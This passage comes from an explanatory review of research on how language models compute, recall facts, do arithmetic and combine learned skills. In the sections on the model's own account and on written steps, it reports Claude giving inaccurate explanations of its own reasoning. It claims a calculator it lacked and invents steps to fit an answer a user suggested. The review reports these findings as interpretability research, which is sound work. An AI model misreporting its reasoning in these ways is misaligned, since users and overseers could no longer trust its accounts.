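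The cause seems to be where the model stores facts. It had computed the intermediate result by the fifth layer, so it had to apply the second fact in the layers above. But when it learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers already found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into output, so the upper layers never learned the fact.

For example, suppose a model's early layers store the fact that Elvis Presley was born in 1935. If the model is asked for the birth year of the singer of "Heartbreak Hotel", it first needs those same layers to get from the song to Presley. By then, the computation has already passed the layers that store the date.

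Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the model ran the same layers twice. It could then answer the kinds of question it had failed before. A model can use a stored mechanism only at certain depths, whereas a program can call a function from anywhere, and this seriously limits recombination within a single pass.

A similar limit appears in large models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned invented facts through extra training. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. Perhaps models store facts from ordinary training text at more than one depth because those facts appear in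 many different contexts.

### How models add numbers

Arithmetic is a useful second case because we know what a proper procedure looks like. The clearest example of a learned procedure comes from very small networks that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In modular addition, counting starts again from zero once a sum reaches the modulus, much as five hours after nine is two on a twelve-hour clock.

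The networks had learned to treat numbers as angles. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, and 60° is the position of 2. For a modulus P, the network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/P for some whole number k. It then combines the two angles with identities such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

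It does this for several values of k at once. The researchers confirmed the account by removing the corresponding parts of the computation.

The networks first memorised the sums in their training data. Much later, they quite suddenly began to get new sums right, though the change inside them was more gradual. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the general method had formed before the jump, but noise from the memorised answers was drowning it out. Training then removed the memorised part.

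So a network can start with retrieval and end with a hard-assembled procedure for the same task. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism. These networks also did only modular addition, and a 2026 study, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still uses a simple two-layer network to work out how the circular representation arises.

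Models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic in a much messier way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to do this.

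Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. Others fire when the first number is even. The neurons determine the answer together, by adding up their contributions. In a simplified example, one neuron raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers from 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The only number that all three make more probable is 158, the right answer.

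Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their classification covered 91% of the most important neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems where that rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems where the rule applies because other rules supported the right answer. The problems it got wrong had slightly more rules than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. The rules for the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer less support in total.

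This mechanism is closest to recombination, since each neuron keeps its rule and each problem activates a different selection of neurons. The rules apply in no particular order, and the model neither retrieves whole sums nor does anything like column subtraction. "Without algorithms" is a little strong, because adding up weighted votes is also a procedure. How these models read numbers may also matter. Llama 3 reads 226 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column subtraction needs, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently.

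Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer example of the same idea in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other computes only the exact last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The two paths split the work, much as several attention heads together supply the extra one in off-by-one addition.

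The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature seems to do the same job in a bibliography as in a sum, as both hard assembly and recombination predict.

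How the model uses the result of an addition depends on context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 still push the model towards outputting "9", but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and later parts of the model use the 9 as an intermediate result to reach 27. This is good evidence for recombination, because the addition stays the same while its connection to the output changes, but it comes from a single example.

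### The model's own account

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. Claude described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same approximate and exact paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written. It learns to do arithmetic in whatever way improves its predictions, and no text describes the method it ends up with. The model's explanation is a good account of how to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe how the model added them.

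We therefore can't rely on a model's own account to find out whether it carries out the steps of a task. The model could describe the right procedure fluently whether it had used that procedure, a set of heuristics or a memorised answer.

### More steps than layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often fewer than a hundred, and some tasks seem to need thousands of steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that it can often get the right result without taking the steps one by one. They studied finite automata, devices with a limited number of states that move from one state to the next according to the latest input:

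new state = δ(old state, input)

The simplest example keeps track of whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. It starts at "even" and changes state whenever the input is 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A single transformer layer can get the same answer as the automaton without passing through the states in between. An attention head can attend to all six inputs at once and in effect count the 1s, and the MLP block can then convert 4 into "even". Working through the states in order takes six steps, so a transformer that used one layer per step would need six layers.

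For other automata, a network can merge the inputs in pairs. In the parity example, two 1s in a row cancel out, so the network can replace them with "no change" before computing the current state. Each layer halves the number of inputs, so eight inputs need three layers and a thousand need about ten. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a shortcut of this kind exists for every finite automaton, a result Klein uses in discussing what language models model. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the input.

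Networks also learn such solutions in training. The researchers trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best networks got over 99% right on new sequences. They can't have memorised the answers, because training covered at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

These shortcuts are valid methods, but the versions the networks learned were fragile. If ones and zeros are equally likely, a sequence of 100 inputs usually has between 40 and 60 ones and practically never has 80. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd or even has therefore had no chance to learn the answer for 80. As expected, accuracy dropped when the researchers made ones more or less common than in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. A network that updated its state one step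 at a time wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't need the count. Testing on unusual inputs can therefore reveal differences in method that don't show up in ordinary test scores.

### Steps written as text

Liu, Ash and colleagues also got transformers to take the steps one by one. They trained the transformers to write down the state after each input and to rely mainly on recent text, so each step required only the last written state and the next input. These transformers stayed accurate on unusual and longer sequences.

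Writing out its reasoning also lets a language model work one step at a time, and it gets around the storage problem that Zhang and colleagues found. Once a model has written "Elvis Presley", the name passes through the network again from the first layer, so the early layers that store the date can act on it. The models that couldn't combine two invented facts silently could do so when they wrote out the steps.

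When a model writes out its steps, part of the assembly takes place outside the network. The weights don't have to store the order of the steps, because the model can choose each step after reading the last. The mechanisms that carry out a single step may still be entirely fixed. The model could then be solving a long problem by recombining stored operations on a larger scale than a single pass allows.

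The steps a model writes out may not show how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of which involved calculations the model claimed to have done. In one, a problem required the square root of 0.64, and the model's written steps matched its internal ones, which included working out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

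In the third case, Claude had to multiply that cosine by 5, and according to the prompt, a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the result was therefore 4. Internally, it had divided the 4 from the prompt by 5 to get a cosine that fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its written steps to arrive at the new one. With the square root, Claude got 8 from 64 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

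These are three hand-picked examples from one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples show that unfaithful reasoning happens, but not how often. Newer models have also had much more training in written reasoning.

One check is to alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. But the example with the hint might well pass this check. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might go on to multiply by 5 and answer 3. The step would affect the answer, but the text still wouldn't show that the original answer came before the step. Researchers therefore have to find out where a written step came from as well as what it leads to.

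## Can skills learned separately be combined in ways never seen in training?

A model that writes out its steps can solve a long problem by joining short operations it already has. But if its training text contained the same operations in the same order, the model may only be repeating a familiar sequence. Good evidence for recombination therefore has to come from combinations the model has never seen. To show that combinations are new, some researchers argue that there are too many for any training text to contain them all. Others train models on invented material, so that they know exactly what is new.

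### A counting argument

Suppose there are 1,000 basic language skills, such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to, and each paragraph draws on five of them. The number of possible sets of five is:

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

With 100 possible topics, there are about 825 trillion combinations of five skills and one topic. A training text of 10 trillion tokens, cut into paragraphs of 100 tokens, has 100 billion paragraphs. Even if no two paragraphs shared a combination, the text would cover only about one combination in 8,000. If each paragraph used ten skills, it would contain 252 different sets of five, and the text would still cover at most about 3% of the combinations.

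*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) bases its argument on this kind of count. Nearly every new text draws on a combination of skills that was absent from training, so a model that could handle only familiar combinations would predict new text badly. Language models predict new text well, so they must handle many unfamiliar combinations.

The theory assumes that each text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that simple questions can test whether a model has understood the text. For example, after "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", one could ask who feared violence. Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's mistakes on such questions closely track its excess error, which is the part of its prediction error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Some error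 is unavoidable because people can continue a sentence in many ways. Finally, they assume that excess error falls by about half whenever developers make both the model and its training text ten times larger, as earlier measurements suggest.

A low average error could still hide complete failure on many skills, if the mistakes all fell on texts that needed those skills. Random mixing limits how far this can happen. Suppose a model fails on a share θ of texts, and each text needs k skills. Then at most a share α of skills can have a failure rate above βθ, provided that:

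H(θ) < kθ × D(αβ, α)

H(θ), the entropy, measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. D, the relative entropy, measures how unlikely random mixing is to tie those texts to the same few skills. If a model fails on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills, the formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than about 31%. If the model fails on 5% of texts, the same guarantee holds for pairs of skills, and at 2.5% it holds for sets of four.

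Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills individually. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then be good at most sets of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the model can't have seen most of them.

The weakest assumption is that texts mix skills at random. In real text, legal reasoning tends to come with legal vocabulary, and sea metaphors are rare in tax advice. If skills cluster, new texts mostly repeat familiar combinations, and a model could predict them well without being able to handle unusual ones. Arora and Goyal allow for separate kinds of text, such as news and science, but still assume random mixing within each kind. Their guarantee also covers only texts like those in the training data, and they deliberately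 do not specify what combining skills involves.

### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, tested the idea with randomly chosen combinations of skills, whether or not those combinations occur naturally. They listed 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings and 100 fairly rare topics, then asked models to illustrate k of the skills in a short text on one of the topics. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence had to show more than one skill. In a text about duelling, GPT-4 combined metaphor and everyday physics by saying that a duellist's victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground.

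GPT-4 graded the texts, and Llama 2 graded a smaller set. A text earned one point for each skill it used and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Each model had three attempts at every combination, and the best one counted. In a stricter version, the researchers left out common skills and gave no point for a skill the text named.

| Share of combinations with full marks, as graded by GPT-4 | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
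|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. In a large public collection of web text, the remaining skills each appeared at a rate of at most 1.44% on average, and the topics at a rate of at most 0.22%. With 50 billion sentences, the expected number of occurrences of a given combination of five skills and a topic is:

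0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the combinations should occur in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so more than a third of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, the expected number is 0.001, while the success rate is 8%.

GPT-4's training text is secret. The argument for five skills fails if that text was twice as large as the public collection, but the argument for six would hold even if it was fifty times as large. The calculation also assumes that the skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. This assumption may fail for texts such as a rhetoric textbook, where a single page might illustrate a dozen of the skills.

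The grading was also uncertain. Llama 2 gave its own largest chat model full marks on 90% of two-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%. Human grades were not a better standard, because the graders disagreed with one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade.

A more basic objection is that showing several skills in one text is different from composing functions. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and a logical argument in the next without either depending on the other. In g(f(x)), g takes the result of f as its input, and the order matters. Skill-Mix is good evidence that GPT-4 could satisfy new combinations of constraints, but it doesn't test whether a model can use the result of one skill as the input to another.

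### Learning to compose functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this second ability with 25 functions that change strings of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess from the names what the functions did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts each letter in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into "ab" and then "«a»«b»". In the opposite order, the result is "«a»«a»«b»", because the quotation marks separate the two a's and func_16 has no repeats to remove.

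Researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They then divided the functions into two groups and used reinforcement learning to train the model on compositions of functions from one group, rewarding only correct final answers. The tests used compositions from the other group, whose functions the model had learned individually but never practised combining.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
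|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised combining more than two. These results rule out retrieval of stored answers and show that the model learned something about composition that applies to new functions and greater depth. What it learned could be a fixed routine, such as "work out the innermost function, write down the result, and continue outwards". The model would then be recombining functions using a stored method that it learned in training.

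The errors support this interpretation. After practice on single functions, the model got about 90% of them right. Applying three functions in turn with that accuracy would have solved about 73% of the three-function problems (0.9³), but the model solved almost none. In more than half of its failures it ignored the composition entirely, for example by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors were in carrying out individual functions.

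Practice in composing string functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After the composition practice it solved 35%, compared with about 20% after practice on single string functions. A model that had practised composing string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

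Combinations of skills differ in structure as well as depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself and sorted the solutions by shape. An expression like (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, with one operation on each side of the multiplication, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests its operations on the right. The models could solve puzzles that needed shapes absent from training, but they learned balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right.

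### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Their main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

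*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in a set of school maths problems, a model got 29 wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. With that many attempts, a model may sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning, but the original model already got these problems right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

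Getting better at choosing between known methods can also look like a new ability. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited a different type of puzzle, but at first the model chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which to use, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50–60%, and no new methods appeared.

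The best opposing evidence comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on invented rules for replacing strings with single letters, so they knew everything it had seen. They then limited the length of its solutions, which made harder problems impossible to solve one rule at a time. The original model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

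It did so by merging steps. If one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused such shortcuts on later problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. That model also used one kind of shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. If the merged step also has its own mechanism inside the network, recombination during training can produce hard assembly.

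This result conflicts less with the sceptics' result than it seems to. The original transformer failed partly because it ran out of space, and with a longer limit it might have solved some of the same problems one rule at a time. *What Outcome RL Buys* therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong, and it found that such gains were rare.

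The distinction between a new ability and greater reliability is also unclear for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making individual steps more reliable can create new abilities. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. It is correct to call this either a new ability, since the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, or an improvement in reliability. But greater reliability doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' result, because the model was already reliable on single functions and still couldn't compose them.

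Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the problems. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve new problems of that length on the first attempt, but no more likely to solve them within 128 attempts, as the sceptics would expect. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations also made the models better at problems with 15 to 20, by both measures. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

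### What the training data must contain

A model has to meet the component skills in pretraining before it can combine them, though a little exposure may be enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue gave models the same kind of arithmetic story problem in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems, with two operations. When that setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to carry over their skills from the main setting during reinforcement learning. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems in the rare setting with up to 20 operations.

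Learning skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them in new ways. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to edit lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 in [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might start with the same insertion, then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single-step tasks often improved performance on those tasks but did little for composed ones, while training on composed tasks improved both.

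Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 30 steps without error only 21% of the time. Earlier steps also produce lists unlike those the model saw when it practiced single steps. The gap was largest when a task had separate branches whose results the model had to merge, even though the individual steps were easy.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Models were taught pairs of skills separately through reinforcement learning, and in almost all cases they couldn't solve problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found an exception in programming. A model that had learned to write several kinds of simulation, including ones of moving and rotating boxes, solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways, up from almost none. The paper suggests that this worked because simulation code can be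 joined module by module, while the mathematical problems call for a new strategy. When a simulation problem needed a different kind of solution, the model's success rate stayed near zero.

A model can get practice at joining steps during pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their transformer saw replacements that shortened a string, and whether those replacements followed one another. When they kept the number of replacements the same but broke up the sequences, the model rarely saw sequences it could compress, and it no longer developed useful shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

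Reinforcement learning also needs some correct answers to reward. When *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applied it directly to compositions of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3%. Training the model first on composed examples brought accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.

A model can combine skills in a way it never saw in training, even when the training data contained no combination of the same length. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on ordinary maths problems joined in pairs, with the answer to one feeding into the next. On chains of three problems, a model with four billion parameters then scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on unjoined problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78%, compared with 58%. The Countdown result suggests that practice in combining skills can even come from a different subject,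 as long as the model already has the individual skills.

Models can therefore combine separately learned skills in new ways, but in most of these experiments the model also had to learn how to combine skills. Ordinary training text contains many recipes, proofs and programs in which one step uses the result of another. So a large model that handles a new combination has probably had a lot of practice combining other things.

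## How much does success depend on resemblance to the training data?

The last section covered new combinations of parts the model had already been trained on. A task can also be unfamiliar because it follows an unusual rule or because its correct answer is an improbable piece of text.

If a model works by retrieval, its accuracy should fall steeply as questions become less like its training text. If it uses a general procedure for the task, its accuracy should fall much less, because a routine that moves letters along the alphabet works for any message. Few results match either prediction exactly, so the pattern of a model's failures matters as much as their number.

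### Rare answers and altered rules

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that a network trained to predict text should be better at producing probable text, even when a task has only one correct answer. One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 was also far better at rot-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, than at a shift of two places, which few people use.

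Retrieval would explain this, but so would a general procedure that makes mistakes. Suppose a model works out each letter with occasional errors and then chooses the most plausible reading. It will correct its errors in an ordinary sentence, but in an unusual one it may replace correct words with more plausible ones.

In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Tom McCoy tried to separate retrieval from calculation by having GPT-4 write out its steps as it decoded shift ciphers. Pure retrieval should succeed only at common shifts, while an error-prone procedure should do worse the further it has to count. Accuracy peaked at rot-13, the common 13-place shift, but it also declined with distance. It rose again for the largest shifts, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. Changing only how probable the answer was could move accuracy from 26% to 70%. GPT-4 therefore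 seems to have carried out the shift, helped by memorization and by how likely the text was.

Another way to test for dependence on familiar material is to change a rule that everyone takes for granted. If w stands for the background rules and x for the question, then:

answer = f(w, x)

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested language models on 11 familiar tasks, then changed the rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. In the altered chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting places. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, though they usually did better than chance. GPT-4 generally passed simple checks that it had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the gap. *A Survey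 of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) attributes the result to narrow procedures that don't transfer easily between tasks.

Gemma-2 behaved similarly in base 8, where it usually gave the ordinary sum without the correction it needed.

An altered task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu made this point in 2024 about letter puzzles that used a rearranged alphabet. The puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and GPT-4 did this counting badly. When it could run code to count, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

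Models trained to reason in writing depend less on whether a task is familiar. When McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it was much better than earlier models at rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Current models can write and run a short program that decodes any shift or adds in any base, so their accuracy on such tasks is a poor guide to what the network itself computes.

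### Written reasoning in a very small network

A language model's written reasoning could be an imitation of reasoning in its training text, as Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One was rot-13, and the other moved every letter along one position, turning ABCD into DABC. The network learned to apply two operations in a row, writing out the intermediate result.

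The network was always right on the kinds of problem it was trained on. It was almost always wrong on a pairing of operations that was missing from its training, and it also failed on strings a little longer or shorter than those in its training data. A small amount of extra training on the new problems fixed these failures. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training adds to the set of familiar cases without giving the network a general method.

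Critics objected that the network was too small. It had four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, compared with thousands in large models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke added that the task did not allow for much of what reasoning models do, such as noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.

The lack of variety in the training may matter more than the size of the network. Li and Webb's small networks, described earlier, formed rule-like mechanisms much more readily when they trained on more symbols and more rules, and the network in Zhao's mirage experiment had only two operations to learn from. Llama 3.1 8B, which had far more varied training, learned to compose functions that it had never practised together. The mirage experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general method, but it is weak evidence about models whose training covers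 most of what people have written.

### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested full-sized models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually while the rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes

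2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. Models that reasoned in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond some point, both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models also began to write less as they approached that point, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

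The most direct evidence on resemblance comes from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves, but it failed an 11-move puzzle about ferrying several pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together. The Apple researchers suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. But the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas the river puzzle requires looking ahead and rejecting moves that lead to a dead end.

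Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper written with Claude, that the test caused some of the failures. The researchers had asked for every move, and 15 discs take 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, the list would need about 164,000 tokens, more than the models could write. The test also marked the models wrong on versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote correct ones.

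The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive, but the objection about output limits explains less, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed well before the list of moves became too long to write. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the recursive solution is a standard textbook programming exercise that a model could retrieve from its training data.

A later replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported both sides. Models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. But they could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable ones.

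In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave each move of a 20-disc puzzle to a fresh run of a small model, supplied the rule for choosing the next move, and took a vote among several runs. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The earlier collapse therefore had much to do with errors accumulating over a long text.

### Passages made of nonsense words

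In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) looked for successes on unfamiliar material, whereas the studies so far looked for failures. They took ordinary passages and replaced most of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with invented ones. They kept the word order, small words like "the" and "with", and endings such as -ing and -ed. Then they asked a model to translate the result into English.

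One sentence from an unpublished text, "He dragged a second chair", became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". In isolation, the nonsense version could mean almost anything, but when the model received the surrounding passage, which was also mostly nonsense, it answered "He dragged a spare chair".

To rule out recall, another test used a sports article on the day it appeared. In the altered version, a player had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards. Each guess narrows the possibilities for the others. The numbers suggest American football, which makes it likely that a later passage about "$12 proose" concerns a contract worth $12 million.

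Gemini mistakenly replaced the Steelers and the Dolphins with the Giants and the Eagles, which are also football teams, and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth". Where the passage didn't determine a word, Gemini filled the gap with something people typically write, much as GPT-4 tended towards probable sentences when it decoded ciphers. Such guesses are more likely to be right when the text is conventional.

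More context can correct a wrong guess. Someone on Reddit asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 reconstructed the post as one from a shopper worried about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef and got nearly every other detail right.

The most extreme case was a passage about American law in which every content word became "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still identified its subject as federal law overriding state law. It also correctly named Massachusetts, although the blanks gave no hint of the state. The passage came from a published study, so it may have been in the training data. But Gemini described a dispute over cigarette labels, while the original concerned hearing aids. Massachusetts once lost a well-known case over tobacco advertising, so the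 model may have constructed a plausible example from general knowledge.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, and that contrasting it with "real" thinking is a mistake. People rely on it too. The two point out that most adults can define an even number, yet often mistake one like 798 for odd. They think notation, diagrams and language help people manage long, exact arguments by letting a pattern-matching mind handle larger patterns.

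These experiments count strongly against retrieval of whole passages, since nobody had written the nonsense versions before and the sports article was new. They are weaker evidence about how the model translates the passages, because either a fixed mechanism or one that forms on the spot could do it. The term "pattern matching" doesn't settle this, since it covers both induction heads, which copy tokens, and the heads that handle abstract rules like ABA. The published cases are also mostly illustrations. The researchers compared the meanings of originals and translations for 150 passages but have not yet published a full analysis.

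### Which training documents an answer draws on

Researchers can try to trace a model's answer back to the training text instead of guessing how familiar the question is. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million training documents.

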